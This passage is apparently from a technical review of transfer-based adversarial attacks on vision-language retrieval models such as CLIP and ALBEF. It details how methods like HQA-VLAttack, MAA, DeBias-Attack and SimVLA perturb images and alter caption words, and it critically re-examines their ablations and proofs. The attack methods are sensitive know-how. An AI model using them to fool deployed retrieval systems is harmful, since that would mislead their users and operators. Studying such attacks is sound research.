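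Each direction leads to a candidate point, one exploratory step from the current image. RAO keeps a candidate if it scores better on the attack's objective than the unaltered photo. This filter is lenient because, after a few successful steps, the current image already scores far better than the unaltered photo, so most nearby points will probably pass. RAO also applies the filter to the average score over a batch of 16 photos, so a candidate that fails on one photo can still pass if it works on the others.

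Finally, RAO measures a new gradient at the current image and at every surviving candidate. Each gradient contributes a step of 0.5/255 up or down for every pixel value. RAO adds the sum of these steps to the current image and clips the result to the budget of 2/255.

### How much the direction search adds

Shen and colleagues tested the image attack without altered captions, using CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and TCL as the target. The R@1 success rates on Flickr30K, in per cent, are:

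| Image attack | TR | IR |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.91 | 18.71 |
| Without direction search | 11.59 | 16.60 |
| Without direction search or augmentation | 5.27 | 9.12 |

The three TR rates correspond to 132, 110 and 50 broken queries out of the 949 scored on TCL. Augmentation (the transformed copies) adds 60 broken queries, and the direction search adds 22. The gain from augmentation is about 5 unpaired standard errors, and the gain from the direction search is only 1.5. The attack's success rate on image retrieval also rises by about two points, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but both rates depend on the same altered photos.

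The comparison also changes several things at once. With the search, RAO can measure gradients at eleven points per step instead of one, and the combined step can be up to eleven times as long. If each point gets its own random transformations, the search also adds more transformed copies. A fairer test would give the plain attack the same step length and the same number of gradients, taken at random nearby points. Without such a test, the comparison can't show that the stored gradients in particular account for the 22 queries.

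### The explanation from interactions

The papers on all three attacks give some version of the overfitting explanation. Gao and colleagues support theirs with an estimate of the information stored in a network's weights, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. With SGA's altered images, the estimate first fell and then rose sharply as the attack went on, while with DRA's it stayed low. The link to transfer is indirect, however, because an attack changes the image, not the weights.

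Jia et al. and Shen et al. offer a more mathematical argument about interactions between pixel changes, based on *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020). Suppose one change alone raises the attack's score by 1, another alone raises it by 2, and together they raise it by 5. The extra 2 is their interaction. In a full image, the interaction is this extra effect averaged over different sets of other changes that may also be present.

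Wang and colleagues proposed that changes that depend heavily on one another are fitted to the surrogate and so transfer badly. They transferred attacks between two families of ImageNet classifiers, ResNets and DenseNets, and found that perturbations whose changes interacted more did less damage on the target. When they penalised these interactions during the attack, transfer improved. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, though it comes from classifiers rather than retrieval models. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) derives the link mathematically, but only under two assumptions about transferability.

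For small changes, the interaction between pixel values $i$ and $j$ is roughly

$$I_{ij}\approx\delta_i H_{ij}\delta_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$ and $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient for $i$ changes as $j$ changes. Doubling the whole perturbation quadruples this number, which is why Wang and colleagues insist on comparing perturbations of similar size.

Jia and colleagues use this approximation to compare SA-AET with SGA. Leaving out the sign operation and clipping, and fixing the weights, their appendix gives an average interaction after $t$ steps of

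$$t^2A+\left[t(t-1)(t-2)w_1+t^2(t-1)w_2\right]B.$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on the model and the photo, and the argument holds only if $B$ is positive. The formula in the main text differs from this one and doesn't reduce to SGA's result when it should. SGA measures every gradient at the current image, so $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, and ten steps give $100A+900B$. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give $100A+306B$, which is lower, consistent with the theorem.

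But the formula's value is lowest when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both zero. The attack would then measure every gradient at the clean photo, which amounts to taking one long step and ignoring the path. Dong and colleagues' classifier results only partly support this, since one step transferred better than ten ordinary steps but much worse than ten steps with momentum. The theorem can explain why measuring gradients nearer the clean photo might help, but not why an attack should take many steps.

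### RAO's proof and the attack it describes

Shen and colleagues make a similar claim for RAO, that its perturbations have smaller interactions than those of an ordinary multi-step attack. Their proposition leaves out the sign operation and clipping. The proof also drops the filter and the sum over several points, and replaces RAO's candidates with a single point, the average of all past perturbations.

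The result depends on this last replacement. To a first approximation, every gradient equals the clean photo's gradient $g$, so with a step size of one the perturbation after $k-1$ steps is $(k-1)g$. The average of the past perturbations is half that, $\frac{k-1}{2}g$. The gradient in the proof is therefore evaluated closer to the clean photo, much as in SA-AET, and the interactions shrink.

RAO's real candidates lie in the other direction. Each starts at the current image and adds another step. Because the weights sum to one, that step is approximately $g$, so the candidate lies at about $kg$, further from the clean photo than the current image. Applying the same approximation to all three cases gives these average interactions after ten steps:

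| Where the attack measures its gradients | Average interaction |
|---|---|
| At the average of past perturbations, as in the proof | $100A+450B$ |
| At the current image, as in an ordinary attack | $100A+900B$ |
| At the current image and ten candidates, as in RAO | $100A+1{,}082B$ |

The last row averages the eleven gradients to keep the perturbations similar in size, and assumes that exploratory and ordinary steps are equally long. If $B$ is positive, as the proof requires, RAO's interactions are larger than the ordinary attack's, so applying the proof's method to the points RAO actually uses gives the opposite of the proof's conclusion.

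Even this calculation is only a rough guide to RAO, because the sign operation and clipping have a large effect. If all eleven points give the same sign, their steps add up to 5.5/255, more than the whole permitted range of 4/255. Even an eight-to-three split moves an unaltered value by 2.5/255, which exceeds the limit.

Clipping may therefore dominate from the first step. RAO has only one stored gradient at that point, and its weight must be one, so all ten candidates are identical. If they pass the filter and their new gradients agree, RAO immediately pushes almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget. The proof instead assumes that the perturbation grows steadily over ten steps.

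So the proposition doesn't explain RAO's measured gain. A simpler possibility is that combining gradients from several points cancels some of what is specific to the surrogate, as averaging over transformed copies does. The interactions would be fairly easy to measure. Wang and colleagues show how to estimate the average over all pairs by adding or removing one pixel change at a time, which takes two extra model runs per sampled pixel value. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report such a measurement for their attacks.

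## Pulling towards mismatched pairs and disturbing internal features

Apart from RAO, the attacks since SGA mostly lower the similarity between a photo and its own captions. But a search fails only when a wrong caption scores higher than all the right ones, so an attacker can also raise the scores of wrong captions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, found that on ALBEF, SGA and DRA lowered a photo's average similarity to its own captions but also lowered its similarity to other photos' captions. That wastes part of the effort, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

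Other attacks still push the photo away from its captions, but they also target the encoder's internal layers or remove part of the gradient before each step.

### A contrastive loss for the attacker

Let $s_+$ be a photo's similarity to its own caption (the positive), and $s_1$ and $s_2$ its similarities to two wrong captions (the negatives). CLIP's training loss for these three is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}}.$$

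An attacker can run PGD to raise this loss. With similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 7, so the fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33.

The gradient shows how much the loss rises as each similarity rises. The table compares it with the gradient of the plain objective, $-s_+$:

| | Own caption | Wrong caption 1 | Wrong caption 2 |
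|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the plain objective | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the contrastive loss | −2.79 | 2.65 | 0.13 |

The contrastive gradients sum to zero (apart from rounding), so the loss doesn't change if all three similarities fall by the same amount. Suppose one pixel change lowers all of them by 0.2, and another lowers the photo's similarity to its own caption to 0.54 and raises its similarity to the first wrong caption to 0.56. An attack using the plain objective would select the first change, even though it leaves the ranking as it was. The second change puts a wrong caption on top and raises the contrastive loss to 0.81, so an attack using that loss would select it instead.

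The loss also gives far more weight to the closer wrong caption. If $u_+$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the caption vectors, the photo's embedding moves roughly along

$$0.27\,(u_1-u_+)+0.01\,(u_2-u_+),$$

almost straight from the right caption towards its nearest rival.

The pull towards mismatched captions can reverse the direction of an attack. In the earlier example with three photos, the beach caption was at 20° and the grass caption at 50°. If the beach photo starts at 15° instead, pushing it away from its own caption turns it towards lower angles. After a 25° turn, to −10°, its similarity to the beach caption has fallen from 0.996 to 0.866, but its similarity to the grass caption is only 0.5, so the search still succeeds. The contrastive loss turns the photo the other way, past its own caption. After 25° in that direction, the photo is at 40°, where the grass caption ranks above the beach caption,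 with a similarity of 0.985 against 0.940.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a photo rarely gets stuck like this. SGA breaks over 97% of ALBEF's queries without using any wrong captions, so a contrastive loss can add little on the surrogate. Its value depends on how it affects transfer.

### VLP-Attack

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, combined contrastive losses with gradient steps that each change the photo and the caption together. Their VLP-Attack gives every word in the vocabulary a score at every position in the caption. It samples a blend of words from these scores, and because the blend varies smoothly with the scores, the attack can compute their gradient.

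The objective has five terms. The main one, with a weight of 8, lowers the similarity between the altered photo and the altered caption. The others have a weight of 1. Two of them keep the caption fluent and close to its original meaning, and two are contrastive:

- The image–text loss pushes the altered photo away from the original caption and reworded versions of it, and does the same for the altered caption and versions of the photo.
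- The image–image loss pushes the altered photo away from transformed versions of the original and pulls it towards random photos from the test set.

VLP-Attack takes ten steps with momentum, at a budget of 16/255. The ablation used CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and Flickr30K as the test set. BLIP-2 is a successor to BLIP. The figures are for text retrieval at R@1 and give the fall in recall, in points, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates elsewhere:

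| Version | ALBEF | TCL | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 11.5 |
| Without the image–image loss | 31.0 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 6.9 |
| Without the image–text loss | 30.6 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 10.1 |
| Without either | 27.6 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 5.5 |

Removing both losses lowers the score by 6 to 18 points, so together they clearly help. Removing only the image–image loss, which pulls the photo towards wrong images, lowers it by two to five points. This doesn't isolate the effect of the pull, because the same loss also pushes the photo away from the original.

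### HQA-VLAttack's average wrong caption

HQA-VLAttack works on batches of 16 photos with their captions. It first replaces one word in each caption, choosing the version least similar to the clean photo. It then disturbs the image encoder's internal layers to get a starting image, and finally runs PGD on a contrastive objective, with SGA's five image sizes and the usual budget of 2/255. For each size, PGD raises

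$$-10\sum_{t\in P}\cos\left(E_T(t),E_I(v')\right)+\sum_{t\in N}\cos\left(E_T(t),E_I(v')\right).$$

$P$ contains the photo's own captions, both original and altered, and $N$ contains the altered captions of the other photos in the batch.

This objective has no exponentials, so a close wrong caption counts no more than a distant one. As with SGA's loss, only the sums of the caption vectors matter. If every photo has five captions, $P$ has 10 members and $N$ has 75. Each caption vector can be split into a part that all captions share and a part of its own. The photo's own captions contribute the shared part with a total weight of −100 and the wrong captions with +75, which leaves −25. The wrong captions therefore cancel three quarters of the push along the shared direction. That push lowers all the scores together and does not help the attack. The pull towards any single wrong caption is weak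 by comparison.

Liu and colleagues found that larger batches make the attack more successful, which fits this account. This is also their best evidence that the wrong captions contribute, because a larger batch adds wrong captions but leaves the photo's own captions unchanged. Their main ablation removes the entire contrastive stage, which weakens the attack on TCL but also removes the push away from the right captions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, the shared part would cancel at 21 photos per batch, and with larger batches the attack would start pulling photos towards the average caption. Liu and colleagues chose a batch size of 16 to limit computation.

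### SADCA's changing contrast

*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* describes SADCA's contrast as dynamic and as progressively breaking the link between photo and caption. If the wrong captions stay the same throughout, the photo may end up next to one that only the surrogate places nearby. Changing the captions between steps plausibly makes this less likely.

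SADCA also varies its inputs. It crops random regions of the photo, enlarges them and applies further random changes. It also joins pairs of captions, as in "A dog runs on a beach. A wet dog plays by the sea." A joined caption describes more of the scene than either caption alone, and an enlarged crop shows one part of it in more detail.

The paper's supplement keeps the dynamic contrast and swaps these augmentations for three older ones. DIM is Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, SIA transforms blocks of the image separately, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks. The supplement also reports SGA with SIA, so one can compare the two objectives under the same image transformation. The text-retrieval rates from ALBEF at R@1 on Flickr30K are, in per cent:

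| Attack | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA with SIA | 94.10 | 47.48 | 53.77 |
| Boosted SGA with SIA | 99.37 | 49.82 | 54.79 |
| Dynamic contrast with SIA | 99.58 | 70.55 | 73.18 |
| Dynamic contrast with DIM | 94.73 | 73.37 | 74.46 |
| Dynamic contrast with BSR | 98.74 | 77.30 | 78.80 |
| Complete SADCA | 98.52 | 81.10 | 85.44 |

Replacing SGA's objective with the dynamic contrast adds 23 points on CLIP-ViT. SADCA's augmentation adds less than four points over BSR on CLIP-ViT, which is just under two unpaired standard errors. Its lead over BSR is clearer on CLIP-CNN. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the larger gain, since the boosted SGA takes about as long to run as SADCA. The two attacks may still alter their captions differently. The ablation also doesn't separate the crops from the joined captions.

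### Contrastive losses that didn't transfer

In preliminary experiments, Ren and colleagues built two contrastive losses, a triplet loss and a circle loss, from the current image-text pair and other pairs. But these mainly raised white-box success and brought little or no gain on other models.

The form of the loss could explain part of the disagreement. An attacker's triplet loss is

$$\max(0,\;s_+-s_1+m),$$

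and PGD lowers it until the wrong caption leads by the margin $m$. The gradient is then zero and the attack stops. Take the similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 again, with a margin of 0.05. On the surrogate, the attack turns the right caption's lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.05, a shift of 0.15. If the same pixel changes have half the effect on another model that started with the same similarities, the right caption still leads there by 0.025. A circle loss weights each similarity by its distance from a target value, so its push also fades as the attack succeeds. HQA-VLAttack's objective has no such stopping point.

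The choice of wrong captions may matter too, because the nearest wrong caption in the surrogate may not be the nearest in the target. An attack that averages over 75 captions, or keeps changing its set of captions, depends less on which one is nearest in the surrogate.

Or the gains may belong to something else in the successful attacks. SimVLA, Ren and colleagues' own attack, uses no wrong captions, but it was tested at the same budgets as HQA-VLAttack. Their text-retrieval rates on Flickr30K at R@1 are, in per cent:

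| Surrogate and target | SimVLA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 63.65 | 73.02 |
| CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | 55.56 | 74.07 |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 52.52 | 52.15 |
| CLIP-ViT to TCL | 23.18 | 24.66 |
| CLIP-CNN to TCL | 25.92 | 22.13 |

HQA-VLAttack does much better when the target is closely related to the surrogate, but otherwise the two perform about equally. This looks like a milder version of what Ren and colleagues saw, with the contrastive loss helping most on models that resemble the surrogate. SADCA's results don't fit that pattern. From CLIP-CNN to ALBEF, with SIA in both cases, SADCA's dynamic contrast scores 42.46% and SGA scores 19.29%. SADCA's image budget was probably 8/255, since its rates for SGA match those at that budget, and pulling images towards wrong captions may require a budget larger than 2/255 to work on a model unlike the surrogate.

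Contrastive losses can improve transfer, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the wrong captions. Running the same attack with and without the loss terms for wrong captions would measure this directly.

### Disturbing every layer of the encoder

All the objectives above use the final embedding, which depends heavily on how a model was trained. A ViT-B/16 encoder has twelve layers before that embedding, each with an output for every patch. The early layers respond mostly to local details such as edges and textures, which nearly any vision model needs. An attack that corrupts those features might therefore harm models whose final embeddings have little in common.

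VLATTACK, which Yin, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. It takes an image and a text, and PGD lowers the similarity between the altered image $v'$ and the original $v$ in every block of the encoder:

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\cos\left(F_{l,j}(v'),F_{l,j}(v)\right),$$

where $F_{l,j}$ is the output for patch $j$ at layer $l$. The attack also replaces words, then searches back and forth between the two for a combination that works. Liu and colleagues class it as a query-based attack because this search uses the target model's answers.

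Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, tested how well VLATTACK transfers. These are their text-retrieval rates on Flickr30K when the attacks alter only the images, with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate. CLIP-L is a larger CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 encoder:

| Attack | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-L | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 90.55 | 7.48 | 8.94 | 2.82 | 5.16 |
| SGA | 98.04 | 15.58 | 15.33 | 5.11 | 7.06 |
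| VLATTACK | 99.88 | 8.34 | 13.41 | 2.92 | 6.11 |

VLATTACK is the strongest of the three on the surrogate but transfers less well than SGA, which uses only the final embedding. If corrupting early features automatically harmed other models, we would expect VLATTACK to transfer better. But SGA also benefits from its resized copies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attacking different layers.

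### MAA's enlarged crops

Zhang, Bai and Huang argue that an attack can overfit to a ViT's fixed patch grid. The grid cuts every image at the same places, so an object that crosses a patch border is always split in the same way. Their Meticulous Adversarial Attack (MAA) still disturbs internal layers, but does so using enlarged crops of the image.

MAA enlarges the altered photo by a factor of 1.25 to 2 and moves a crop window across the whole photo. In each area, it takes a crop, shifts the window by less than a patch width, and takes another. At a factor of 1.5, a patch 16 pixels wide covers less than 11 pixels of the original's width, and the small shifts change where the patch borders fall.

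PGD then lowers the sum of two similarities, one between the crops and the original photo at many layers, and the other between the crops' final embeddings and the caption. MAA takes 40 steps within a perturbation budget of 4/255 and draws new enlargement factors every ten steps. It attacks the captions with BERT-Attack, replacing one word in each.

As written, the formula compares each crop with the whole original photo. A patch in the crop usually shows a different part of the scene from the patch at the same position in the original, so their features differ even without an attack. Comparing each altered crop with the same crop of the clean photo would better isolate the attack's effect.

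The ablation removes the internal layers and the crops in turn. CLIP-ViT is the surrogate, and the rates are for text retrieval on Flickr30K, in per cent. The last row, from the paper's main results, shows what the word changes achieve alone:

| Version | CLIP-L | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MAA | 54.36 | 72.23 | 32.45 | 41.42 |
| Without internal layers | 45.02 | 57.81 | 27.63 | 32.77 |
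| Without enlarged crops | 25.47 | 38.83 | 12.62 | 13.91 |
| BERT-Attack | 24.79 | 30.27 | 9.18 | 9.59 |

The crops matter most. Without them, MAA still attacks every layer but does little better than BERT-Attack against CLIP-L, ALBEF and TCL. With the crops, attacking the internal layers adds 5 to 14 points, and most of these gains are well beyond sampling error. So internal features can help an attack transfer, but apparently only when its inputs are varied enough.

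MAA's advantage over DRA also depends on the surrogate. When attacks transfer from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, MAA scores 73.05% and DRA 51.64%. With ALBEF as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues report 39.14% for MAA and 38.93% for DRA on CLIP-ViT, a difference of two queries, and MAA leads by at most three points on the other models. ALBEF's image encoder is also a ViT-B/16 with the same patch grid, so if the fixed grid were the main obstacle to transfer, MAA should have had a large lead with ALBEF too.

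### Weighting the layers

HQA-VLAttack makes its starting image with a similar procedure but weights the layers unequally. It adds random noise to the photo, then uses PGD to lower its patch-by-patch similarity to the original, multiplying each layer's average by a weight. The weight is the cosine similarity between that layer's summary vector and the top layer's. The top layer therefore has a weight of 1, and if an early layer's similarity is 0.2, damage there counts a fifth as much as the same amount at the top.

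Liu and colleagues arrived at this rule by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how far the final output moved. Skipping a higher layer moved it more. They didn't use these effects directly as weights because the top layers would then dominate, which they expected would overfit the attack to the surrogate. The similarity between summary vectors rises more smoothly.

Zhang, Bai and Huang want MAA to reach the early layers because those are less specific to one model, but Liu and colleagues give the early layers the least weight in HQA-VLAttack. Weighting the layers equally made HQA-VLAttack less successful on TCL, but TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, the surrogate in that test, so the two models' high layers are probably similar. A test on CLIP-CNN, which has no transformer layers in common with ALBEF's image encoder, would give better evidence of which layers transfer.

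### Subtracting the surrogate's own preferences

HQA-VLAttack uses the wrong captions to cancel a push that all captions share, while DeBias-Attack tries to cancel a push that comes from the surrogate itself. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, estimate the surrogate's push by attacking a nearly empty image. They make this image by averaging all the photos in the dataset into one blur and adding a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 2/255. The image shows no recognisable object, so they reason that a perturbation made on it must reflect what the surrogate responds to, not what a photo depicts.

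Some evidence supports this. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, perturbations made on the average image or on pure noise lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations made on real photos. The average-image and noise perturbations kept more of their effect on CLIP-CNN, which is closely related to the surrogate.

DeBias-Attack maintains three perturbations. Each of its eight steps goes as follows:

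1. It updates a main perturbation on the real photo, lowering the similarity to the caption.
2. It updates a reference perturbation on the blurred image with fresh noise. An extra term keeps its effect on the photo's embedding different from that of the main perturbation.
3. It adds each of these to the real photo in turn and measures the gradients there, $g_m$ for the main perturbation and $g_r$ for the reference.
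4. It subtracts most of the part of $g_m$ that points along $g_r$.
5. It adds the corrected gradient to the gradient of a third perturbation, the one it will deliver, and moves every pixel value of that perturbation according to the sign of the sum.

After each image update, the attack also picks a new replacement for one word, whose position it chose at the start. The corrected gradient is

$$d=g_m-\beta\,\frac{\max(g_m\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

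with a strength $\beta$ of 0.9. For two pixel values, let $g_m=(1,4)$ and $g_r=(2,2)$. Their dot product is 10 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 8, so the attack subtracts $0.9\times1.25\times(2,2)=(2.25,2.25)$ and gets $d=(-1.25,1.75)$. If the delivered perturbation's own gradient is $(0.5,3)$, the sum is $(-0.75,4.75)$. The first value moves down and the second moves up. Without the correction, both would have moved up.

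Varying $\beta$ isolates the correction, because everything else stays the same. The text-retrieval rates from ALBEF at R@1 on Flickr30K, with a budget of 8/255, are in per cent:

| Strength $\beta$ | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.26 | 56.93 | 59.26 |
| 0.5 | 92.25 | 61.10 | 64.62 |
| 0.8 | 91.30 | 66.47 | 67.13 |
| 0.9 | 91.89 | 70.06 | 70.88 |
| 1.0 | 89.46 | 63.93 | 66.92 |
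| 1.5 | 88.72 | 61.60 | 64.50 |

The correction adds 13 points on CLIP-ViT and nearly 12 on CLIP-CNN, while the rate on TCL falls slightly. One would expect this if the correction removes something ALBEF shares with TCL but not with CLIP. The sharp peak at a strength of 0.9 may be partly luck, and Yu and colleagues found it by testing on the same target models. At the other strengths they tried, the gain on CLIP-ViT is still a substantial four to ten points.

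The drop on TCL is uncertain because the paper reports two figures for the same setting, 97.68% in the main results and 91.89% in the ablation. The two sets of results agree exactly on both CLIP models. SA-AET scores 96.20% on TCL in the main results, so DeBias-Attack is either slightly ahead of it or clearly behind.

It is less clear that the subtracted part is peculiar to the surrogate. Yu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the subtraction raises the target's loss if the target's gradient points against $g_r$ and has no effect if the two gradients are unrelated. A direction that only the surrogate responds to would be unrelated to the target's gradient, so by this result, removing it would not help. The sign step, which the approximation leaves out, may explain why removing it could still help. Each pixel value can move only up or down, and removing a large surrogate-specific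 part can let a smaller part that the models share decide which.

The attack also measures $g_r$ on the real photo, paired with the current version of its caption, which differs from the original by at most one word. So $g_r$ probably also contains some of the shared signal. The dataset average seems to matter little. A plain grey image with the same slight noise scores 68.71% on CLIP-ViT, only 11 queries fewer than the average image with noise. The average image without noise scores 65.89%. The correction might therefore work partly by steering the attack away from any direction it has already found. Subtracting the gradient measured on a second, ordinary perturbation of the same photo would test this. If that worked equally well, the blurred image would be unnecessary.

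## Choosing which word to replace, and how many stages to run

The attacks described so far differ mainly in how they change the pixels, but much of their success against CLIP comes from replacing one word per caption. SGA, DRA and SA-AET choose that word as BERT-Attack does, by masking each word in turn and picking the one that changes the caption's embedding most. Ren and colleagues object that the word that matters most to the sentence may have little to do with the link between caption and photo, which a retrieval attack has to break. Their attack, SimVLA, uses the photo to choose the word. It also omits SGA's third stage, which picks the captions again after the photo has been altered.

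### Words that matter to the sentence but not to the photo

Ren and colleagues give the example of a photo of a dog with a ball, captioned "a dog plays with a ball under the guidance of owner". Masking "owner" could change the caption's embedding a lot, because it removes the only person mentioned. But the photo doesn't clearly show an owner, so replacing that word may do little to separate the caption from the photo.

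SimVLA first adds random noise of up to 32/255 to four copies of the clean photo $v$ and averages their embeddings:

$$c=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}E_I(v+\delta_i).$$

As with SGA's noisy copies, the target never receives these. SimVLA then masks each word of the caption $t$ and picks the position

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{KL}\left(c\,\|\,E_T(t_{\setminus j})\right),$$

where $t_{\setminus j}$ is the caption with word $j$ masked. This is the word whose absence leaves the caption furthest from the photo. BERT suggests replacements for it, and SimVLA keeps the one least similar to $c$.

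This example uses the dog caption, with invented angles in place of the KL divergence. The photo's average embedding is at 40° and the full caption is at 50°.

| Masked word | Caption's angle | Distance from full caption | Distance from photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 62° | 12° | 22° |
| plays | 56° | 6° | 16° |
| ball | 58° | 8° | 18° |
| owner | 34° | 16° | 6° |

The old rule picks "owner" because masking it moves the caption furthest. But masking "owner" brings the caption closer to the photo, from 10° away to 6°. SimVLA picks "dog" because masking it leaves the caption 22° from the photo.

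Other attacks from 2026 also use the photo to choose the word. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) masks each word and compares the result with the original image-text pair. DeBias-Attack, by Yu and colleagues, picks the word that, when masked, leaves the caption least similar to the clean photo and a slightly altered starting photo.

### What each change contributes

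SimVLA makes two more changes to the image attack. Before altering the photo, it drops one word from each altered caption, the one it scores as least related to the photo, so that the attack doesn't target words like "owner". It also replaces PGD with an existing optimiser called MIM-PGIA, which uses earlier gradients to step back to a point where the attack does less damage, computes the new gradient there and adds it to a momentum total. This is meant to produce a perturbation that still works when the image changes slightly.

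Ren and colleagues undid these changes one at a time, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with a budget of 2/255, are in per cent:

| Version | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SimVLA | 52.52 | 56.69 | 63.65 |
| Old word choice | 41.60 | 50.18 | 60.85 |
| No word dropped before the image attack | 51.49 | 57.18 | 63.54 |
| Third stage restored | 45.77 | 51.78 | 62.65 |
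| Without MIM-PGIA | 50.67 | 55.09 | 59.43 |

The choice of which word to replace matters most on CLIP-ViT. Going back to the old text-only rule there reduces the number of successful queries from 428 to 339, a drop of more than four unpaired standard errors. On TCL, the success rate falls by less than three percentage points, and perhaps by less than two, because a second test of the text-only rule gives 61.85%. Only the second test's figure corresponds to a whole number of TCL's 949 queries. The second test gives 42.94% on CLIP-ViT, so the new rule's gain there is large in both tests.

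Choosing a better word may help more against CLIP because changes to the captions account for most of the attack's success there. Halving SimVLA's image budget to 1/255 lowers its success rate on TCL from 63.65% to 46.26%, but on CLIP-ViT only from 52.52% to 47.61%.

The noise itself doesn't seem important. Ren and colleagues also tried rotated, resized and cropped copies, which scored between 49.20% and 51.17% on CLIP-ViT. Cropping did slightly better than noise on the other two models. Averaging the photo's embedding with the caption's scored 50.80%, so most of the gain comes from using the photo at all.

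There is no clear evidence that dropping a word helps. It adds one point on CLIP-ViT, which is less than half a standard error, and subtracts half a point on CLIP-CNN. Ren and colleagues point out that two surrogates drop the same word 35% to 56% of the time, compared with 9.37% for random choices. This agreement suggests the choice isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that dropping the chosen word improves the attack.

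The rule may also drop the wrong word. It drops the word whose removal leaves the altered caption closest to the photo, which may be the word the attack has just inserted to push the caption away from the photo. If "cat" has replaced "dog", masking "cat" could easily bring the caption closer to the photo than masking "owner" would. The image attack would then use a caption that mentions neither animal. Counting how often SimVLA deletes its own replacement would show whether this happens.

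### Removing the final text stage

Restoring the third stage lowers SimVLA's transfer rate to CLIP-ViT by nearly seven points. Ren and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting to the surrogate, and tested that explanation on SGA. With all three stages, the average similarity between altered photos and captions on ALBEF was −0.093. Without the third stage, it was −0.083, so the attack separated them slightly less, but the transfer rate to CLIP-ViT rose from 32.39% to 35.71%.

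That gain is 27 queries, or 1.4 unpaired standard errors, but SGA also improved by nearly eight points on CLIP-CNN, which is much harder to put down to luck. Ren and colleagues then removed the third stage from DRA and SA-AET as well. The text-retrieval rates from ALBEF at R@1 are, in per cent:

| Attack | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 35.12 | 45.84 |
| SGA without stage 3 | 35.71 | 42.82 | 46.68 |
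| DRA | 36.69 | 39.59 | 48.16 |
| DRA without stage 3 | 36.56 | 42.70 | 47.10 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 45.40 | 54.69 |
| SA-AET without stage 3 | 38.18 | 44.17 | 53.00 |

Deleting the second text stage lowers SA-AET's average success rate in text retrieval, although Ren and colleagues say the deletion benefits all three attacks on average. SA-AET's rate rises by 0.37 points on CLIP-ViT but falls by more than a point on each of the other two models. DRA gains three points on CLIP-CNN and loses a little elsewhere. If simply repeating the attack made the captions overfit to the surrogate, all three attacks should have improved without the second stage.

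A better explanation is that SGA's third stage chooses the same position as the first, because it starts again from the clean captions and masks words by the same text-only rule. It differs only in comparing the replacements with the altered photo instead of the clean one. Deleting the third stage therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping it and scoring the replacements on the clean photo.

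As with LSSA's captions, scoring candidates against the clean photo often works better, because the pixel changes have less effect on the target than on the surrogate. Suppose the clean photo is at 30° and two candidate captions are at 10° and 80°. An attack that scores them against the clean photo picks the caption at 80°, which is 50° away. But if the image attack has turned the photo to 60° on the surrogate, the third stage picks the caption at 10°. On a target where the same pixels turn the photo only to 35°, that caption is 25° away, while the caption at 80° would have been 45° away. The third stage therefore gives a more extreme result on the surrogate and a weaker one on the target, as Ren and colleagues measured.

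DRA and SA-AET already include the clean photo when they choose their final captions, so deleting the stage should affect them less. This mostly holds, though DRA's gain on CLIP-CNN suggests that the weight it still gives to altered photos does some harm.

The table also adds to the evidence that DRA's advantage over SGA on CLIP comes mostly from its captions. With all stages, DRA leads SGA by more than four points on both CLIP models. Without the third stage, it leads by less than a point on CLIP-ViT and is level on CLIP-CNN. Removing that stage also shrinks SA-AET's lead over SGA on CLIP-CNN from ten points to little more than one. On TCL, SA-AET keeps a six-point lead, so its changes to the image attack seem to help there.

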